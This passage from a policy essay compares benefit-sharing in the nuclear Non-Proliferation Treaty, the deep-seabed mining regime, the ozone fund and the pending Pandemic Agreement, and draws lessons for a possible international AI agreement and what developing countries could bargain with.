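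Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. It specifies no sum, fund or schedule.

Under Article VI, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them, but nobody has set a deadline.

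Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval.

The treaty's duties differ in precision. An inspector can establish that several kilograms of plutonium are missing, but it is much harder to prove that a nuclear power has failed to negotiate in good faith, or that a rich state has facilitated less exchange than it could have.

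### How the Agency checks, decides and helps

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes to the Agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the records at each plant, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They mainly look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. The Agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

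Inspections work best at the sites a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while appearing to comply with the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but it is voluntary. Brazil and Egypt are among those that have declined, partly because they object to taking on new duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

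The Agency's board has 35 member states. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. Each has one vote and none has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, despite Russia and China voting against. The board can suspend the Agency's assistance to a state in breach. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, it suspended more than twenty projects there in whole or in part. For stronger measures it must turn to the Security Council, where the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes.

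Inspections also depend on access. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. In a June resolution, the board of the IAEA (2026) again called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance. In September the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

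The assistance comes through the Agency's technical cooperation programme, which supplies training, equipment and expert advice in about 150 countries. In the 2026 forecast, 27% of the programme's money goes to human health, which includes cancer treatment, and about 5% to nuclear power. States are eligible if they belong to the Agency, even if they have not joined the treaty. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, receives technical cooperation, so this help is only loosely tied to the promise in Article II.

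### Who has to pay

The Agency's regular budget consists almost entirely of assessed contributions, which members must pay according to a scale that the General Conference sets. Most funding for assistance projects comes from voluntary contributions. The figures below come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

| | Safeguards and other verification | Technical cooperation |
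|---|---|---|
| Main funding for 2026 | €171.4 million, 39% of the operational regular budget | Target of €98 million for the Technical Cooperation Fund |
| Who pays it | All members, as an assessed contribution | Members that choose to |
| If a member does not pay | It is in debt, and may lose its vote after two years' arrears | It owes nothing |
| Other money | €51.3 million of planned work depends on extra donations | €35 million expected in extra donations; €31.1 million from assessed dues for staff and management |

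A developing country is billed for the inspection system whether or not it receives any assistance, and other members decide each year how much assistance to give. Rich members pay most of the cost of both. But a donor can halve its contribution to the assistance fund without breaking any rule, and a recipient whose project loses its funding has no claim against anyone.

The Group of 77 (2025), the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, complained that unfunded projects had reached about €59 million, nearly 60% of the fund's budget that year. Every year the Agency approves sound projects that then wait for a donor. Extra donations can shorten the queue, but they let donors pick the projects they like. In a statement to the Agency's budget committee, the Group of 77 (2026) said that resources for assistance were still not "sufficient, assured and predictable", and that promotion, safety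 and safeguards should have equal weight in the budget. The fund's target will stay at €98 million in 2027, so inflation will reduce its value. But the regular budget is also frozen in nominal terms, so donors have not singled out assistance.

In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna argues that technical assistance is a core duty under the Agency's founding statute. That is a fair reading of the statute. Iran has an obvious interest in stressing the point while inspectors are kept out of most of its sites, but developing countries with no dispute over inspections make the same argument.

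Making contributions compulsory has helped less than one might expect. The planners forecast €92.1 million in core project funding for 2026, or 94% of the target, though members agreed the target knowing what donors would tolerate. By contrast, the EU reported that €124.2 million in assessed dues was unpaid, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The EU (2026) told the board in June that more than half of members had not yet paid that year's dues, and that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget, and The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that both have increasingly paid late. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes new limits in October on American funding for such agencies. A powerful state can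 thus weaken the bargain without leaving it. The legal duty still matters because late dues remain a debt, but a poor state cannot collect it.

Technical cooperation is therefore a form of mutual assistance, but unlike Rawls's duty of assistance, it has no target at which it ends and no minimum that any state owes.

### Unequal members and privileged outsiders

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (later succeeded by Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Later tests do not count, so India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. The same is true of Pakistan and Israel, which also stayed out.

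India's test led to another grievance, over export controls. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries reacted to the test by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments and agrees on common export rules by consensus. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless all of that state's nuclear activities are under safeguards. They apply extra conditions to enrichment and reprocessing technology, even when the buyer is a treaty party that has broken no rule.

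Many developing countries think this breaches Article IV, because a group that most of them do not belong to decides how much exchange is "possible". The suppliers can answer that a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with time and adjustment, enrich it for bombs. That is a good reason for caution about enrichment but a poor one for denying the buyers a vote on the rules.

In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the suppliers' group exempted India, a state outside the treaty, from its requirement of full safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian from its military facilities, place the civilian ones under inspection and maintain its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons. Defenders of the deal correctly point out that inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors. But other states had given up weapons partly to obtain this trade, and in 1995 the treaty's parties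 had agreed that new supply contracts should require full safeguards. India's large market, weapons and useful strategic position gave it a strong outside option, and it received better terms than many members.

North Korea shows how a member can use the treaty and then leave it. It joined in 1985, when it hoped for Soviet reactors, but accepted inspections only in 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The following year the United States promised fuel oil and two modern reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993.

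The other parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes it. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear device, but it did not punish the withdrawal itself. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while the state remains a party to the treaty, so a member can build up material and skill under inspection, then end the inspections by leaving. The treaty does not require a state that leaves to return what it gained.

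The parties review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American delegates insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the United States then tried to save a separate decision on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

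The Iran dispute was the immediate cause of the conference's failure, but the draft had already lost most of its substance on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers, though at odds over much else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the draft lost a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February. The failure did not change any state's legal duties, and the next conference is due in 2031.

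### Whether the 1995 renewal answers the objection

Critics have long said that the bargain was unfair from the start. It rewards five states for having tested nuclear weapons early, requires inspections of states that disarmed or never armed, and lets the five judge their own progress toward disarmament. The American and Soviet governments also wrote most of the draft. Other states won changes, and Mexico in particular pressed for stronger wording on peaceful technology and disarmament, but they could not alter the treaty's division of countries into two classes.

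The usual reply is that states accepted these terms and later renewed them. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts that Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, without a vote. By then they had 25 years of experience with it, and most of the states that had stayed out in 1968 had joined.

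This is strong evidence that most members thought themselves better off inside. They had good reason to, because a state that gives up the bomb gets the same promise from its neighbours, which protects it even if the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes this shared security among the unarmed states as part of the treaty's foundation. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can know how many there would have been, but today there are nine, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s.

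The treaty's renewal in 1995 is weaker evidence that the terms were fair. Article X offered a choice between indefinite extension and one or more fixed periods, and a majority could bind the rest. A dissenting state could have withdrawn, but the main suppliers had required full safeguards since 1992, so leaving would have raised suspicion and probably not increased trade. The extension was also part of a package in which the nuclear powers supported further arms reductions and a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty has still not entered into force, the Middle East zone does not exist, and the suppliers exempted India from the rule on full safeguards that the parties had endorsed in 1995.

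The nuclear powers have kept part of their promise. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to the estimate in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But some nuclear powers are now expanding their stockpiles, and the other states gave up the chance to make another extension of the treaty depend on further cuts when they renewed it indefinitely.

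The critics are right about how the gains were divided and about which promises anyone can enforce. They are wrong if they mean that consent was a sham or that the unarmed states got nothing. A state's willing signature shows that it expected to gain, and the 1995 decision shows no more than that.

### What carries over to AI

The financing of the nuclear bargain is the part that applies most directly to AI. If poorer states accept AI rules in return for training, testing equipment or access to models, they have reason to ask that the assessed budget fund this help and include a reserve to cover late payments. They also have reason to ask what happens to the help if a supplier or donor withdraws.

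Inspection is harder to transfer to AI. Natural uranium is fairly common, but highly enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, and a state needs large plants to make them. Nuclear accounting is possible because a kilogram moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one. Someone can copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while leaving the original in place, so counting the original will not reveal the copy.

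Advanced chips are a closer match for nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making AI chips. Training the largest models also takes huge, visible sites. Belfield concedes that the argument would weaken if better algorithms reduced the computing power required or if developers learned to spread training across many places. Even without those changes, controlling chips would do more to limit who can train new models than who can run copies of existing ones.

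Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, and weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a state's uranium is to weapons grade. A general-purpose AI model that helps a clinic write software may also help someone attack a hospital's network. Suppliers can reduce this risk by providing remote access to a model and monitoring its use, but the recipient then depends on a supplier that can cut it off.

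The governments of the first nuclear powers held their own weapons, so they could make promises about them directly. Frontier AI developers are companies, which a treaty can usually bind only through national law. This complicates an AI treaty, but nuclear inspections already cover private companies in this way. IAEA inspectors enter privately owned power stations in Japan because the Japanese government agreed to safeguards and its law requires the owners to comply.

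A greater difficulty is that nuclear inspectors mainly check states without the weapons, while an agreement on frontier AI would need to check the states that build the most capable systems. The NPT offers little precedent for that, because the nuclear powers open only civilian sites of their choice. Poorer states also have less to trade than in 1968. Sweden could have built a bomb, so its promise not to was worth something to Washington and Moscow. Few governments could now afford to train a frontier model, so they give up almost nothing by promising not to. Chesterman expected the gap in autonomous weapons to close soon, and if other dangerous AI capabilities spread as well, a poorer state's restraint would again be worth trading assistance for. Until then it would have to bargain with its market, its data or its willingness to enforce common rules.

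## Sharing by treaty in seabed mining, ozone protection and pandemics

The nuclear treaty left assistance to the goodwill of donors. In later negotiations over the deep seabed, the ozone layer and pandemics, developing countries asked for firmer promises: part-ownership of a resource, a fund in which they hold half the votes, and a fixed share of vaccine output. They won all three on paper, but how much they have received varies widely and has depended largely on what richer states stood to lose if developing countries stayed out of the agreements.

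### Minerals that belong to everyone

Potato-sized lumps of ore called polymetallic nodules lie across large parts of the deep seabed and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a dense field between Hawaii and Mexico, holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of them, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The zone lies outside every country's waters, and in the 1960s only companies from a few industrial countries had any prospect of reaching it. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, argued that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind, which no country could take for itself. The Policy Center for the New South traces the principle from Pardo's proposal to a 1970 General Assembly resolution that the United States voted for.

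The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made the idea binding on its parties. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* sets out the convention's general rules for the seabed beyond national waters. No state may claim and no company may own any part of this seabed. All rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, made up of the member states, manages them on mankind's behalf. The Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the income and give particular consideration to developing countries.

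Few treaties come closer to global redistribution than the seabed mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A country's share does not depend on whether it took part in the mining, and the payments do not end when a target is met. Beitz argues that nobody deserves to be born on top of rich minerals, and his argument applies even more easily to minerals that nobody lives above. But the Convention shares only one source of income and sets no limit on inequality between countries.

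The negotiators designed a way for developing countries to mine the seabed themselves instead of waiting for royalties. A company applying for a contract had to survey an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would give the company one site and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. The Enterprise had no money or machines, so the member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half through guarantees for its debts. Contractors also had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology, on fair commercial terms, if it could not buy something equivalent on the open market. A ceiling on seabed production protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

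### Why the United States refused

In April 1982 the negotiating conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan announced in July that he would not sign it. He accepted most of the text, including its rules on navigation and fishing, but not the part on seabed mining.

His administration objected to paying for a state-run competitor to American firms, to the compulsory sale of technology, to the production ceiling and to the voting rules. Each country has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, where important decisions need two-thirds. The 36-member Council makes most of the decisions about mining, and Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, expected developing countries to hold between 22 and 25 of its seats. They might therefore reach two-thirds of the Council, or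 24 seats, without a single industrial state. The American delegation complained in 1982 that the countries most affected by the Authority's decisions would lack a proportionate voice.

The Convention also provided for a review conference 15 years after commercial mining began. If the conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could adopt changes that would bind all members, including those that had voted against them.

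The complaint about the technology clause was one of the weaker ones, because the clause required a sale at a commercial price and applied only when the Enterprise could not buy elsewhere. The review clause was a more serious problem for anyone who thinks a state should choose its own obligations. A member would have agreed in advance to terms that nobody had yet written, and the American constitution requires the Senate's approval for treaties. The United States could also do without the treaty, because a 1980 law let American companies apply for seabed licences at home, and mines on land supplied plenty of metal in the meantime. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

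### The agreement of 1994

The Convention needed sixty ratifications to take effect and got the sixtieth in November 1993. Nearly all of them came from developing countries, which would soon have to pay for the Authority with no mining income and without the states that had the capital and ships. The Soviet Union had also collapsed, and few governments still wanted an international state-run mining company.

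In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994). It rewrites the mining rules and prevails wherever the two treaties conflict.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it no money, and it must begin with joint ventures |
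| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy an equivalent | The Enterprise and developing countries look to the open market or joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling, but trade rules limit subsidies |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | The review clause no longer applies |
| Council votes on substance | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Generally two-thirds, provided that no chamber has a majority against |

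The chambers are the main change in the voting. Four Council seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining and four to major exporters. Each of these groups is a chamber, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form another. A proposal with 33 votes in favour fails if the three members against it all sit in the same four-member chamber. The Assembly can also decide on money and most mining questions only after the Council makes a proposal, so it can no longer overrule the Council on those matters.

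Wolfrum points out that the drafters reserved a consumer seat on the Council for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States. The United States keeps its right to this seat however the world economy changes, and Wolfrum compares this to permanent membership of the Security Council. It held a Council seat from 1996 to November 1998, while the agreement let states that had not yet ratified take part as provisional members, and has had no seat since.

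The 1994 agreement also shows how flexible consent can be. Any state that now ratifies the Convention also accepts the 1994 changes. States that had supported the agreement in the General Assembly applied it provisionally from November 1994, unless they gave notice otherwise. The agreement needed forty states to enter fully into force, including at least five developed countries with an interest in seabed mining, so developing countries could not bring it into force alone.

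Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and the claim to a share of the income, but lost the guaranteed means to mine for themselves. This was probably a reasonable compromise, because the Enterprise's funding depended on states that were refusing to join. Britain, Germany and Japan then joined, and the Authority now has 172 members. Negotiators had made many of the changes for the United States, but it signed the 1994 agreement without ratifying it, and the Senate has never voted on either treaty. Developing countries had made their concessions without securing American membership first, and had no way to reverse them.

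### Mining outside the Authority

No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so there has been no mining income to share. The Authority has approved exploration but has not finished its rules for commercial extraction.

To prevent indefinite delay, the 1994 agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider and provisionally approve a pending application. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made this request in 2021. The deadline passed in 2023, while members were still arguing about whether they could reject an application.

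The company then turned to the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed licensing under the 1980 law. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a rule in January 2026 that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial recovery together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of that area overlap sites the company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority.

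NOAA now expects to rule on the application by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). This decision concerns certification, after which NOAA would still have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). The Metals Company expects to complete the process by the first quarter of 2027. Conservation groups have already sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the same subsidiary. They complain that the public could not see the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

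Whether the United States may do this depends on what it has consented to. It never joined the Convention, so the ban on private claims does not bind it as a treaty rule. Critics reply that the ban has become customary law, and Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the United States has treated the Convention as a statement of customary law. But American governments have generally excluded the mining rules from that position and have objected to them since the early 1980s, so they can claim the exemption that customary law gives to persistent objectors. One counterargument is that the United States voted in 1970 for the principle that nobody may appropriate the seabed.

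The Convention does bind its members, which must not recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules. This could make American licences less valuable. The Metals Company is looking for processing plants overseas as well as in the United States, and an overseas plant may well be in a member state. If members refused the metal, a company with an American licence would need American plants or a buyer in one of the few other countries outside the treaty. It is not yet clear whether members will refuse it.

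Meanwhile the Authority is divided. Its Assembly ended in July 2026 without a mining code, and more than 45 states want a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental damage, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). The Authority has also been examining whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries broke their exploration contracts. The subsidiaries went to the Convention's tribunal, which in July ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested and to follow due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) describes the orders as the first of their kind. The same corporate group is defending its rights under the treaty while seeking a licence from the United States, the largest state outside it. American licensing requires no payment to the Authority, so developing countries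 would have no share to claim if the company mined under an American permit.

### Paying for the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had released most of them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before starting cuts, and could increase their use up to that level in the meantime.

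Negotiators also used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying outside the Protocol. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force, and later rules covered exports to non-parties and imports from them of products such as refrigerators. Non-parties that could show they met the same controls were exempt, so the restrictions penalized CFC use more than refusal to sign.

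These trade limits put pressure on small countries, which had to import the chemicals or sell their products abroad. The limits mattered less to India and China, which had large home markets and made CFCs themselves. The two countries had about 2 billion people in 1990. If each person had used 0.3 kilograms a year, they would have consumed 600,000 tonnes, more than half of world use in 1986. If India and China had stayed out of the treaty, growth in their use could have offset most of the cuts in rich countries.

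China and India declined to join the Montreal Protocol on its 1987 terms. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem and that a few Western companies held the patents on the substitutes. China pressed for an international fund. India wanted countries to be obliged to cut CFCs only if they received the technology for substitutes. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change, where the sums would be much larger. It agreed after winning a clause stating that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

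The parties agreed on a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. India did not get its strict condition, but the amended Protocol comes close. It acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on finance and technology. A country that has done all it can and still falls short because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. Nuclear assistance has no equivalent provision, so a state whose cancer clinic loses its funding must still admit inspectors.

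### How the fund works

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of following the Protocol compared with carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory needs $1.5 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the equipment will save it $300,000 in running costs over the period the fund counts, the incremental cost is $1.2 million. If a company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, the fund deducts that share and pays $900,000. It does not pay to expand the factory or to provide a clinic for its workers.

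Industrial countries contribute according to the UN's scale for sharing its own costs. A committee of fourteen, seven from donor countries and seven from recipient countries, approves the projects. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With everyone voting, seven donors and three recipients would make two-thirds, but the proposal would still fail because three is not a majority of the recipients. Nor can the recipients force a payment through without a majority of the donors. In practice the committee has worked by consensus, and each side knows that the other could block a proposal.

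The parties use a similar double majority to speed up cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already covers, so neither donors nor recipients can tighten the schedule without a majority of the other group. The new schedule binds every party, including those that voted against it. This power resembles the one that the United States rejected in the seabed treaty, but it is narrower because adding a new chemical still requires each state to ratify an amendment.

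Every UN member has joined the Protocol. The fund has approved more than $4 billion for projects since 1991, and countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2016 the parties extended the system to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main replacements for CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) finds that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, and that both began to fall in developing countries that year. No one can say how much of this is due to the fund, because the grace period, the trade limits and cheaper substitutes worked at the same time.

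The parties can also check one another's figures, because the chemicals collect in air that anyone can sample. This kind of check would be hard to copy elsewhere. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a gap between countries' figures for the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23 and estimates from atmospheric measurements. The measurements show that some country's figures are wrong, but they don't necessarily identify the country.

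The parties still negotiate the fund's size every three years. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new and the rest is unspent money from earlier. The previous figure was a record $965 million. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the package covers a little over half of the lower estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate and says it deals with the efficient use of unspent funds. Using idle money is reasonable, but it does not show that the panel overestimated the need.

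The same panel expects the need to drop to $600–700 million by 2033 to 2035. The payments have a defined purpose and should decline as countries achieve it, so the fund is a clear example of mutual assistance. A country that has replaced its last HFC air conditioner will have no further claim on the fund, even if it is still poor.

### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

Drug companies need samples of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. The country where an outbreak starts may be the only one that has them, and may be among the last to receive the vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would struggle to afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with an arrangement for pandemic influenza, under which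 manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines, medicines or other help.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its output of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as it produced them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its output and offer WHO the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products by risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

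For example, a factory making 100 million doses a month would give WHO at least 10 million and aim to offer it another 10 million at a low price. It could sell the other 80 million to anyone. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half of the world's people, so 20% of the doses is far less than they would get if doses were shared equally per person. Those doses could still protect health workers and the elderly in the first months, when vaccines are scarcest and the poorest countries usually have none.

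The main text sets the percentages, but countries left the working rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and they cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until they finish that annex. They planned to finish by May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed to ask for more time (WHO, 2026). After another meeting in November, they were aiming for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Once the Agreement opens for signature, it will need sixty ratifications to take effect. As of December 2026, it does not oblige any state to act or any manufacturer to supply doses.

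### Why the annex is hard

Most of the difficulty comes from the difference between a pathogen sample and its genetic sequence. A laboratory can withhold a sample until the recipient signs a contract, but once someone posts the sequence in a public database, anybody can copy it. Vaccine makers can now start from the sequence alone, as Moderna did in January 2020, so a company may never need the sample.

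Developing countries therefore want users of sequences to identify themselves and accept binding terms. Developed countries have argued for anonymous access, which would make it practically impossible to tell which company owes something in return, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, an article sympathetic to the developing countries' case. Researchers do rely on open databases in the first days of an outbreak, and any registration system that slowed them would lead to deaths in poor countries too. But a user can register in a few minutes, so speed alone probably doesn't require anonymity. The harder disagreement is about whether a company that registers must also owe vaccines.

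Negotiators also disagree about the contracts, the network of laboratories that would handle the samples, and what counts as a benefit. The Agreement puts access and benefits on an equal footing, but a country hands over a sequence in the first week, while the vaccine arrives months later, when the manufacturer's own government may want every dose. In 2021 India, a major supplier of COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, halted most exports when its own cases surged.

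The United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025 and left WHO a year later. American vaccine companies, which include some of the world's largest, could still sign contracts with WHO because the contracts bind firms, not governments, but the US government could restrict their exports. It has also been negotiating health-aid agreements with individual African governments, asking for access to pathogen samples in return. If enough governments agree, the United States will get the samples without accepting any duty to share vaccines through WHO.

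### What each side could withhold

| | Seabed | Ozone | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | 172 members, without the United States | Every UN member | No state yet |
| What the parties share | Income from mining, so far nothing | The extra cost of following the rules, more than $4 billion | A target of 20% of output, at least half of it free |
| On what condition | Companies mine under the Authority's contracts | Recipients phase out the chemicals | Manufacturers sign contracts and countries share pathogens |
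| What developing countries could withhold | Votes and legal recognition | Restraint in their future use of CFCs | Samples and early sequences |
| What richer states could do without them | Mine alone or buy metal from land | Cut their own use but fail to protect the ozone layer | Use sequences that others publish |
| If a powerful state refuses | It licenses its own companies | It loses trade, though none has stayed out for long | Its companies may sign, but it can limit exports |

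In the seabed negotiations, developing countries had a strong principle and enough votes to adopt a text. But no one needed their votes to collect nodules, and industrial countries had other sources of metal. Developing countries' leverage was the secure legal title they could offer miners, which is valuable to a company that must borrow billions. This may be why The Metals Company has kept its contracts with the Authority while applying to the US government for permission to mine.

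If India and China had refused to join the ozone treaty, they would have harmed people in rich countries for as long as they stayed out, just by continuing to build refrigerators in the cheapest way. Their own people would have been harmed too, but their growing use of CFCs made the threat believable. A country that withholds a virus is in a weaker position, because its leverage lasts only until another country finds the same virus, often a matter of days, and because delaying a vaccine puts its own people at risk.

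Bargaining strength is only part of the explanation. The ozone fund was cheap for its donors, initially at $80 million a year or less, and American officials had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were already developing substitutes to sell. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no harmless substitute to sell, and the two leading states regard each other as rivals. A fund for poorer countries would remove one obstacle to an AI treaty, but the rivalry would remain.

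### What developing countries hold in AI

Many countries outside the AI frontier will probably join an agreement only if they get a share of the benefits, according to *Global Governance of AI*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Whether they can insist on a share depends on what those building frontier AI would lose without their participation.

In AI, the asset that resembles pathogen sequences is data. Developers have already copied most of the public web, and no government can take that text back. Countries still control unpublished material, such as hospital records, farm surveys and recordings of languages with little written text. A government could license this material in return for access or money, but only before releasing it. The price is unlikely to be high, because frontier models can do most of their profitable work without it.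 The material is worth most to companies that want to serve the countries it comes from.

A few states mine enough of certain minerals to influence their prices. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in 2025 and then set quotas, the price more than doubled. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel. However, these metals matter more for batteries than for AI chips, and the ore usually needs processing elsewhere. China refined 78% of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure quoted by PJ Media. Seabed nodules contain both metals, so American seabed licences could eventually weaken the countries that mine them on land, which would receive no royalties in compensation.

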